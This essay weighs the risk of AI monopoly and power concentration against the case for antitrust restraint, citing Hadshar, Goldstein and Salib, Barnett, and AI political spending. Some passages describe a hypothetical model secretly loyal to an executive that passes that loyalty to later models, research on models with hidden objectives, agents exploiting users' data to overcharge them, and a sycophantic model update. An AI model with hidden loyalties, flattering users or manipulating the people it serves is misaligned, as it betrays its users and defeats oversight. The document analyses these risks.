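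How soon this could happen is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences collectively gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is a reason not to rely much on either answer.

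None of this requires a monopoly. Five competing developers could automate the same jobs as one, perhaps faster. Market dominance affects who collects the money. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour. A company that captured 1% of that would take in $500 billion a year, around thirty times what all candidates and groups combined spent on the 2024 US federal elections. In a competitive market, customers would get more of the gain through lower prices, and no single company would have so much to spend on politics.

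Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and employed, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, officials would have more reason to please the companies. Some writers call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on revenue from oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people.

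Norway has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. But Hadshar suggests that Norway may instead be healthy because it depends less on oil, which by her rough figures provides about 30% of its government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. The United States is still far from a dangerous level of dependence on sources other than its people, since income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

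Control of information would make resistance harder. A company whose assistant summarises the news for millions of people can influence their opinions without lying, through what the assistant mentions first and what it leaves out. Hadshar worries less about the general public than about journalists and courts, who do much to check power and may need AI to keep up with the material they have to read.

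The intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which each model helps build the next, could also turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so competitors and regulators might not know how far ahead the leader was. The other links in the argument could all occur in a market with several strong developers, but the feedback loop could produce a lasting monopoly. Its effects would also be the hardest to undo through competition law, since the company could have gained its lead without breaking any rule.

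Governments might then depend on that company for their own work. An official who wanted to check its systems for hidden bias would need tools at least as capable, which only the company might have. In Hadshar's worst case, a model that appears to serve a ministry or an army is secretly loyal to an executive at its developer, and passes that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though these were basic and easy to detect.

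Past tyrannies ended when leaders died, allies deserted them, workers struck or foreign rivals won. Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could weaken each of these checks. A chief executive normally needs a board and senior managers, just as a dictator needs generals, but loyal AI systems could do their work. Strikes have no effect once nobody depends on the strikers. A large enough lead in AI could keep foreign rivals behind, and a model could keep applying a leader's values after the leader's death.

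### Rose Hadshar's scenario of rule by a few

In Hadshar's scenario, there is no coup and the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, relying increasingly on AI systems run by big technology companies. The systems are biased, so the candidates approve of what the companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job. Candidates compete by promising more generous payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

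Her article for 80,000 Hours tells a more detailed story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do research as well as human scientists. The US government, fearing China, places all American AI development under a secret council with nine seats. Apex wins three of them and supplies the council's computers and advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the information that reaches its other members.

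In this story, the government creates the monopoly. It merges the industry because it fears a foreign rival, and then loses the ability to refuse a merger. Even an authority that had stopped every harmful acquisition before 2029 might have been unable to prevent the monopoly.

Hadshar presents both stories as illustrations, and she is more confident about some of their parts than others:

| Step | Hadshar's assessment | What might prevent it |
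|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human workers | "Decently likely" | People move into work that complements AI |
| AI research gives a few developers a large lead | "Decently likely" | Progress slows and rivals catch up |
| Governments serve AI companies because they live on their taxes | "Quite speculative" | Strong democratic institutions |
| One company or country outgrows the rest of the world | "Quite speculative" | It would have to start with more than half of world output and stop its technology from spreading |
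| Powerful companies stop people from understanding what is happening | Little studied, but potentially very important | AI also makes fact-checking cheaper and better |

She considers the argument's steps about technology and work more likely than its political steps, which she doubts most. She expects governments to redistribute some of the gains from AI, and she doesn't expect countries like the United States to take away people's right to vote. She also distrusts predictions that any regime would last forever, although she would want to prevent even one that lasted only ten years.

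### Private governance and human rights in the EU

Most people would encounter corporate control in smaller ways, through a closed account or a decision that nobody will explain. Marciniak, of the University of Gdańsk, studied how the concentration of AI in big technology companies affects rights in the European Union. In a September 2026 paper, he argues that market power can become "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules that the people under them cannot negotiate. For example, a cloud provider decides who gets scarce computing power, and a model developer decides which research its terms allow.

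He considers the danger greatest when a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. A translator whose account is closed by mistake loses a few hours if she can move to an equally good model the same afternoon. But if every agency insists on that developer's system, and the developer replies only with an automated refusal, she loses her livelihood. By this test, size isn't wrong in itself, and a small company could be a threat if its users have no alternative.

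According to Marciniak, concentration affects rights in several ways. University researchers who can't afford industrial quantities of computing cannot check what companies say about their best models, which weakens scientific freedom. Workers face monitoring and automated decisions that their own employer may be unable to inspect, because the data, the model and the expertise belong to different contractors. Communities near data centres bear some of the burden of AI services that other people use. In parts of London, housing projects competing with data centres for electricity connections have had to wait, and a Chilean environmental court required the assessment of a data centre in Santiago to account for climate effects.

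The London and Chilean cases are real, but they are better evidence about the effects of data centres than about the effects of concentration. Twenty small companies running the same number of chips in total would need about as much electricity and water as three large ones. Marciniak connects data centres to concentration by arguing that a few very large buyers can influence how a region plans its grid while keeping the option of building elsewhere. That is plausible, but showing how much difference it makes would require a comparison with less concentrated markets.

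His evidence on jobs is also mixed. Studies found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in exposed parts of the United States. In Germany, robots displaced manufacturing workers, but total local employment did not fall comparably, and in Japan, cheaper robots raised employment. Workers have also won limits on AI through bargaining. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, studios cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, or require a writer to use AI. Such agreements are evidence that people can still challenge how companies use the technology, at least where they have a strong union and the employer still needs them.

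Marciniak acknowledges that concentration is not in itself a violation of human rights, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, not every private company. His paper is a narrative review, meaning that he chose sources to illustrate mechanisms and did not calculate an overall effect. He makes a good case that people can lose practical control over parts of their lives while keeping all their formal rights, but his review can't show how often this happens or how much of it a more competitive market would prevent.

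### Personal AI agents as gatekeepers

An AI agent can act for its user as well as answer questions. It can book a restaurant, compare health insurance plans or order groceries. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for consumers since mid-2026. Colville thinks their goal is to replace dozens of apps and websites with one assistant. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute that Colville helped produce, warns that a few companies could gain both market and political power by controlling these agents.

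A company in that position could charge shops a high commission on each sale, or favour whichever seller paid it most. It could also help sellers with surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge each customer the most they will pay. For example, an agent with access to a traveller's email could find that she must be in Lisbon for a wedding on Saturday. If the agent's owner earns money from airlines, it has a reason to help them charge her more for the flight.

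The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, replies that AI assistants compete intensely, and cites the rapid release of new models. But competition for users may not protect sellers. If five equally popular agents each demanded a 15% commission from hotels, and every traveller used only one agent, a hotel that refused to pay one of them would lose access to a fifth of travellers, whom it couldn't reach through the other four. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The agents might spend some of the commission on better free services for users, but hotels would probably raise their prices to cover it. The problem would be smaller if travellers consulted several agents or still visited hotels' own websites.

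Existing products give some companies a head start. Colville's map of Google's links to its Gemini assistant includes 29 Google products, such as Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, objects that Google has reserved some Android functions for Gemini, and compares this with how the company came to monopolise search. Many people will use whichever agent is already on their phone and find it harder to switch once it has their contacts, habits and passwords.

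France's competition authority issued an advisory opinion on AI agents that describes how competing chatbots could become a gateway. The opinion accuses no company of breaking the law. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold 84% of AI agents. That share is high, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic began with a phone operating system or a popular search engine, so newcomers with good products could evidently still reach the public.

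The effects of AI agents depend largely on whom they serve. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts agents that companies control with agents that users control. A user-controlled agent could make sellers compete and even weaken existing platforms, since it would ignore their advertisements and look elsewhere for a better price. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a June 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, recommends that policymakers ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company.

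The political danger is harder to assess. According to KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research programme at Georgetown University, AI agents may disrupt or replace search engines and social media as the main gatekeepers of information. Hadshar cites the chatbot Grok as an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda, so the motive is real. Her interviewer cited research by Hugo Mercier and others which found that most people still get news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than many assume. Hadshar doesn't expect the reliance on mainstream sources to last, because she thinks people will increasingly learn about the world through AI. She also thinks a subtle bias would be harder to notice than a crude one.

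Colville goes further and suggests that companies could use agents for political coercion, because people would depend on them for essential services. A company would have this leverage over anyone who relied on its agent to deal with their bank and doctor and handle their tax return. He writes that commercial pressure and weak competition will "almost certainly" push companies in harmful directions. This is a reasonable inference from how platforms have treated advertisers and sellers, but the consumer agents are only months old, and he gives no comparable evidence of political coercion.

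### Evidence on political influence

The claim that AI profits buy political influence is easier to test, because American campaigns and lobbyists must report much of their spending. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 a year earlier. Meta reported about $24 million, though it also lobbies on many other subjects. Election contributions are much larger, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections.

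Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not co-ordinate that spending with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded the largest network, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to an analysis of Federal Election Commission records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

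More than two-fifths of that sum, $21.3 million, was spent on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost in June. His defeat is the best single piece of evidence that AI money can punish a lawmaker, which *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes as one of Leading the Future's aims. But one defeat isn't enough to show that the money caused it, especially when millions of dollars were also spent supporting him.

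After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which the campaigners he interviewed attributed to public anger about data centres and jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs then lost, and that the industry also lost its biggest general-election bet, a race in South Carolina. Public First, which had an interest in saying so as Leading the Future's main opponent, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

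The spending's main effect may be to deter legislators, which election results would not show. A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on the Bores race might decide not to propose an AI law at all. Money that a group holds in reserve can deter people too. Bores himself, however, thought that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which would make it partly self-defeating.

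State laws are therefore a better test than the elections. Bores's RAISE Act, which takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026 and protects whistleblowers. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

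The industry did win concessions. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but after technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, then signed a less strict one, SB 53, the following year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Campaign Legal Center believes the industry gained policy influence in return for its donations to his inauguration, but he already favoured light regulation, so it is hard to know how much the donations affected his policy.

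Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

This looks more like strong lobbying than regulatory capture. AI companies have delayed and weakened laws but haven't been able to stop them, and they disagree about which laws they want. Campaign Legal Center's total doesn't show that disagreement because it combines money from people who want tighter rules with money from people who want looser ones. The record is weaker evidence about a future monopoly, because these laws concern safety rather than market power, and states passed them while the industry was divided and unpopular. A single company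 with far higher profits would have more to spend, and no rival would be funding the other side.

### Objections and replies

Hadshar's critics can point to the midterms as evidence that AI companies check one another. Competitors also publicise each other's failures, hire each other's dissatisfied staff and give governments an alternative supplier. These are good reasons to keep several developers in the market. But companies that compete for customers may still share political interests, such as keeping taxes on AI profits low. Hadshar also thinks that the executives of several evenly matched companies could together hold intolerable power. Competition between the companies wouldn't restore the bargaining power of people who had lost their jobs.

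States can also coerce companies through courts, police and armies, or by cancelling contracts and blocking exports. Stead and Hobbs call a dispute in early 2026 a warning shot. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation the company challenged in court.

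The department could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies can already dictate to governments. But it could make that threat because it had other suppliers. A ministry that depended on a single developer would lose that option, and its remaining choices, such as seizing the company, might interrupt the services it needed.

People who fear governments more than companies can cite the same dispute. A president who controlled loyal AI systems in the army and the civil service could ignore the law without needing thousands of officials to co-operate, and Hadshar thinks this could happen even if many AI companies were competing. Some protections against companies would make it easier. For example, government oversight of AI developers might stop an executive from seizing power but give officials the means to do so. Hadshar gave no firm answer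 when asked whom she would trust more. She said some people would rather have Google as dictator because they consider it competent, while others would choose the US government because it represents voters and faces stronger checks. Her preferred measures include training government AI to follow the law and giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best models.

Hadshar argues that people may not recognise a move towards rule by a few in time to prevent it, even though almost everyone would rather avoid it, including most of the rich and powerful people who would lose influence. War, unemployment and arguments over whether AI deserves rights could distract everyone, and the early stages might look like ordinary lobbying and corruption. Owners of capital could also become so wealthy that they accept losing political power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes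 the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can develop from many separate decisions without any actor intending the outcome. If this is right, most people's opposition to the outcome would not be enough to prevent it.

The later steps in the argument remain speculative, and a long chain of uncertain steps sounds more likely as a story than it is. If the argument needs five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain has a 17% chance. At 50% a step, it has a 3% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in that it ignores other possible routes to the same outcome. Still, it shows how a reasonable person could find every step plausible and the conclusion improbable.

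A small chance of something so bad may justify precautions, particularly inexpensive ones with other benefits, such as requiring companies to disclose what their best models can do. It is a weaker argument for drastic measures that would give governments much more control over AI. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now, partly because clumsy efforts could alarm rivals and set off a scramble for power.

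## The case against pre-emptive intervention

The more harm early action would do if no monopoly was coming, the more likely a monopoly must be to justify it. Sceptics think supporters of early action underestimate that harm. If authorities had stopped Amazon and Google from investing in Anthropic in 2023, for example, nobody at the time could have been sure whether this would protect competition or remove one of OpenAI's strongest rivals.

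### Weighing two kinds of mistake

An authority can act against a company that would have done no harm, or leave alone one that goes on to do lasting damage. Economists call weighing these two mistakes the error-cost framework. In *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, a primer for the free-market Mercatus Center, Marar (2024) asks enforcers to weigh the benefit of stopping harmful conduct against the harm of deterring useful innovation. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, made the classic argument for worrying more about needless intervention. He argued in 1984 that a monopolist's high profits eventually attract rivals, whereas a mistaken court ruling stays in force and deters other companies from doing the same useful thing.

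A short formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance of a lasting monopoly if authorities wait, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm that early action would avert, and C the cost of intervening needlessly. Early action saves eH if a monopoly was coming and wastes C if it wasn't. On average it gains peH and loses (1 − p)C, so it pays when

p > C / (C + eH)

Suppose H is 100 and e is 0.5. If needless intervention causes a loss of 10, early action is worthwhile when the chance of a monopoly is above about 17%. If the loss is 50, the threshold rises to 50%. These numbers and the variations below are only illustrative.

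| Assumption | Threshold if C = 10 | Threshold if C = 50 | Who might assume this |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100, e = 0.5 | 17% | 50% | (Starting point) |
| The monopoly would soon collapse, so H = 20 | 50% | 83% | People who expect new technology to topple the leader |
| Later action would avert 30% of the harm anyway, so acting early adds only 20% | 33% | 71% | People who trust authorities to catch up |
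| The monopoly could lead to rule by a few, so H = 1,000 | 2% | 9% | People who fear extreme power concentration |

On the first row's numbers, someone who puts the chance of a monopoly at 30% should support the cheap measure and oppose the expensive one. Sceptics mostly argue that p is low and C is high, and some add that H is small because no technology company leads for long. Supporters of early action reply that H is large, that e is large because late remedies achieve little, and that C is small for measures that only keep the market open.

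### Whether data and users protect an early lead

One reason to think p is high is that an AI company's lead might reinforce itself. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject this argument in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, writing that AI "is not a monopoly, natural or otherwise".

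The argument depends on a change in how developers improve their models. Until late 2024, most progress came from training on ever more human writing. Since then, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They give the model a hard problem whose answer software can check, such as a maths problem. The model makes many attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning, and at first nearly all of them fail. Training then makes the reasoning behind the rare successes slightly more likely, and the process repeats with another problem. Developers most need a large supply of good problems and virtual environments to solve them in, which their engineers can build before the company has any customers.

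Korinek and Vipra had already pointed out that extra user data may help less and less. Goldstein and Salib add that it can eventually do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that too much training on what users like can make a model less useful.

ICLE made a similar argument in comments to the US Justice Department in 2024. It said that having enough data matters more than having the most, and that official reports had accepted the opposite view on thin evidence. For example, the British government's 2019 Furman report on digital competition cited two empirical studies of data advantages, which contradicted each other. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT drew 206.7 million visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot Bard.

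That comparison is now outdated. Google replaced Bard with Gemini, whose app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's early lead was evidently vulnerable, as the sceptics said, but one of its most successful challengers was a giant with its own phone operating system, search engine and chips. It is hard to tell how much Google's data contributed to Gemini's success.

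ICLE takes money from businesses, individuals and foundations and does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch. Its figures on chatbot visits are easy to check, but readers can't tell whether the companies it defends are among its donors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has complained that such gaps in disclosure are common in competition policy, though he did not name ICLE. In one of his examples, an appeals court relied on an economist's study without knowing that the defendants had paid for it.

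Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker when a company's advantage comes from data about individual users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whose theoretical work ICLE discusses, distinguish between what a company learns from all its users and what it learns about each one. Reinforcement learning makes the first kind of knowledge less important, but an assistant with a record of an architect's last five years of projects is more useful to her than an equally good one without it. Her data can keep her from leaving even if it doesn't improve the assistant for anyone else. This advantage helps a company keep customers more than it helps win new ones, so it would slow a rival most in a market where nearly everyone had already chosen an assistant.

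Hagiu and Wright's model also supports the sceptics' case against intervening early. In the model, forcing companies to share data helps consumers when one company is far ahead, because it makes the laggard more competitive, but hurts them when the companies are close, because each has less reason to offer low prices to win users. An authority that ordered data sharing too early could therefore weaken a price war that was already benefiting customers.

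Customers' data might also become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They doubt that such data would favour the company with the most customers, because the developer might have to pay the electrician, and well-designed training could matter more than the number of hours watched.

### Cheap imitators and temporary profits

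Goldstein and Salib accept that a frontier model is expensive to train, but they answer the natural-monopoly argument by saying that rivals can soon match it for much less. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen as quickly in the nineteenth century, they argue, a second railway could have opened within a few years and competed on price.

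Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that outspends its rivals gains only a fairly small lead. If performance were proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.1, for example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79% of the leader's performance. The leader would need about a thousand times as much computing power to double its own performance.

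Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model. V3 was much better than the original GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Their essay says at one point that V3 came a year after GPT-4, but the gap was about 21 months. The $5 million also excludes most of DeepSeek's spending. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, cites an estimate of roughly $500 million for the company's total development and infrastructure costs, and concludes that entering the market still takes a great deal of capital. His conclusion carries more weight because he also opposes early intervention. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research as well, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is true of V3, but someone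 must still pay for the research that the next imitator relies on.

So far their prediction has held up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still only months behind the frontier. Whether that protects customers depends on what they use AI for. A model several months old can summarise a meeting well, but a drug company looking for a new molecule may pay almost any price for the best one. The intelligence feedback loop could also leave the imitators further behind.

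Goldstein and Salib also compare training costs with the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that ChatGPT costs about $5 billion a year to run, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On these rough figures, a training run costs far too little relative to sales to keep rivals out. However, a developer also pays for failed experiments, research staff and the next model, and they attribute the frontier companies' heavy losses largely to research and growth.

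Goldstein and Salib think the public might benefit even if a few companies did earn monopoly profits for a while. Patents work on this principle, rewarding inventors with a temporary monopoly. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from success. In AI, a developer with the best model could charge a high price for a few months until imitators forced it to invent something better. The best policy might therefore be "nothing, at least for now".

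Opponents of pre-emptive intervention object most strongly to treating AI as a public utility, with one approved supplier and a regulator that controls its prices and quality. Leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, and a regulator that backed one approach would lose whatever other companies might have discovered. This is an argument that C in the formula is very large, and it is convincing for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

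The essay is less convincing as an argument against other kinds of early action. It has no measurement showing that today's level of competition is close to the best for innovation, and profits that are useful while temporary stop being useful if they become permanent. The essay also accepts that measures to increase competition fit its analysis, although it doubts that public money for new developers would add much to the huge private investment. This position is closer to Korinek and Vipra's revised one than the essay's title suggests.

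Goldstein and Salib do not oppose AI regulation in general, and both want governments to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. The essay discloses that Goldstein is a research affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on those risks, and that Salib advises the center on law and policy.

The essay also describes a future in which AI companies are enormous but have no market power. World output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%. Each earns $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are today. Customers would do very well. Citizens might still worry, because the companies would be what the essay calls "immensely powerful", and a government could depend on a supplier even if it made hardly any profit.

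### Barnett and *Minority Report*

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, believes that competition authorities have treated AI companies much as the police division PreCrime treats suspects in the 2002 film *Minority Report*. PreCrime arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. It relies on the shared visions of a few psychics and overlooks the dissenting vision, or minority report, that one of them sometimes has.

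Barnett lists actions since November 2023, when Germany's competition authority looked into whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI counted as a merger. Britain's CMA opened a similar inquiry the next month. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. Officials in several countries examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff, and French and American authorities looked into Nvidia's sales practices. In October 2024 the Justice Department, in its search case against Google, asked the court to make the company sell its stakes in AI developers and buy no more. It later dropped that demand but still wanted notice of every AI investment Google made, however small.

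Most of these were inquiries. Britain closed its investigations of Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic, and no authority took action over Inflection. An inquiry takes time, incurs legal fees and may deter some deals, but its C is far smaller than that of a ban. The demand that Google sell its stakes is the only item on the list that comes close to an arrest by PreCrime.

Barnett would leave the partnerships alone mainly because they divide the work sensibly. Developers contribute ideas and engineers, and cloud companies contribute money and computers. He doubts that venture capital funds would have put billions of dollars into an unprofitable company like OpenAI with no proven business model. If authorities had blocked its deal with Microsoft, the independent developer might have disappeared, leaving AI to the largest technology companies. Early action would then have made concentration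 worse. In the formula, e would be negative, so even a very high probability of monopoly would not justify intervening early.

Anthropic's success supports the case against pre-emptive intervention. ICLE warned in 2024 that OpenAI might welcome authorities stopping big technology companies from funding its rivals. Amazon and Google kept investing in Anthropic, and by November 2026 its best model ranked above OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic also raised money elsewhere, so it might have managed without them. But anyone who wants to ban such investments needs to explain who would have funded the competition that followed. The example is weaker evidence against narrower rules, such as one allowing investment but prohibiting exclusive contracts.

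Barnett also points out that the partnerships are not exclusive. OpenAI licensed ChatGPT to Apple, rents computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. By his count, large technology firms took stakes in 648 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly ones that make applications and tools. That total is less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts a company once for each firm that invested in it and gives a small stake in a software start-up the same weight as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

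The dates also complicate Barnett's argument. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and kept a right of first refusal until October 2025. It gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while American, British and European officials were examining the partnership. Barnett treats these changes as evidence that there was little to fear. But the inquiries may have helped bring them about without the expense of a court case, though OpenAI had its own reasons to look for more computing power.

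His most technical argument concerns leverage, the idea that a company can use a monopoly in one market to earn a second monopoly profit in another. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a service that needs both computing and a model, and competing developers sell the model at its cost of $20. A cloud monopolist can already charge $80 for the computing. If it takes over the supply of models and charges $40 for one, it can charge only $60 for the computing, so it earns no more than before. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago used this reasoning to argue that most vertical integration must have some other purpose, such as lower costs.

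Barnett accepts an important exception. In the 1990s Microsoft built its web browser into Windows and made it hard for a rival browser, Netscape, to reach customers. The government's case was that Netscape threatened Windows itself, because programs might one day run in the browser instead. Microsoft stood to gain by protecting its existing monopoly, even if it earned nothing from browsers.

Supporters of early action can use this exception against him. AI assistants threaten Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software as Netscape threatened Windows, so both companies have a similar motive to hold independent developers back. But a motive is not evidence that they have done so. Google agreed in 2025 to rent computing power to OpenAI, the maker of the most popular alternative to Google's search engine. That agreement is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut OpenAI out.

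### What AI competes with

ICLE also warns authorities against defining markets too narrowly. A company that sells AI translation competes with human translators as well as other AI companies, and a business that dislikes the price of an AI system for customer service can hire people instead. An authority that counts only AI products will overestimate the sellers' market power and may intervene unnecessarily.

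This is a good reason to check what customers do, but it will become less reassuring as AI gets cheaper. If translating a contract costs an AI company $1 and a human translator charges $100, the translator stops the company from charging more than $100, but not from charging $50. Economists call a related error the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that du Pont, which made most of America's cellophane, had no monopoly because buyers could use other wrapping. Critics objected that buyers might have been turning to other wrapping only because cellophane was already too expensive.

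### Dynamic competition

Some sceptics think that even a real AI monopoly would not last. They emphasise dynamic competition, in which companies displace one another by inventing new products, over competition between similar products at a given moment. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025) that "market leadership is always temporary in a digital world".

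The article presents AI as proof of its argument. While the Justice Department spent five years suing Google over search, people began to ask chatbots instead, and Google's share of general information searches fell by 8% in 2025. AEI says the court's order that Google share search data with rivals will encourage them to copy an outdated product. It also criticises the FTC's case against Meta for leaving TikTok and YouTube out of its definition of the market, even though the average TikTok user spent over an hour a day on the app and the average Facebook user spent less than 40 minutes on Facebook. A federal judge rejected the FTC's case two months later, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube.

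The evidence on search is weaker. AEI reports that 80% of consumers rely on AI overviews for at least 40% of their searches, but the best-known overviews are Google's own, so many of those people have changed how they search without leaving Google. Calling a monopoly "temporary" also leaves open how long it will last, and the harm grows with time. A monopoly that costs customers $10 billion a year costs them $50 billion over five years and $200 billion over twenty. Google had led the search market for roughly two decades when a court ruled against it in 2024.

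Barnett's list of fallen leaders has a similar problem. It includes Nokia's phone software, Symbian, which dropped from 37% of the market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google released Android and let other manufacturers use it. This is evidence, as he argues, that open products can displace a leader quickly, but Android has remained the world's most widely used phone system ever since, and it now puts Gemini on billions of phones.

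Officials who wanted to act early had search and social media in mind. ICLE quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, as saying that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI". In the late 1990s AltaVista, Yahoo, Lycos and others competed to be the leading search engine, and in the mid-2000s MySpace was ahead of Facebook. Anyone who had judged those markets by the number of strong rivals would have seen no danger. The existence of several good AI models in 2026 therefore does not guarantee that there will be several in 2036.

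But Khan's examples are markets that people remember because one company came to dominate them. Music streaming also began with several strong companies, and it still has Spotify, Apple and Amazon. Social networks also had network effects that drew everyone towards the same service, which AI models mostly lack. Estimating p from this history would require listing the digital markets that once had several strong rivals and counting how many ended up with one, but Khan and AEI have each picked only a few examples.

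## The case for letting AI companies co-operate on safety

Competition can reward carelessness, because a developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. It also makes developers innovate quickly, which is why sceptics of early intervention value it. In September 2026 leaders of four of the biggest AI developers said the industry should slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the co-operation this required would need a waiver from antitrust law. Such a waiver, known as an antitrust exemption, lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid.

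### Competition and caution

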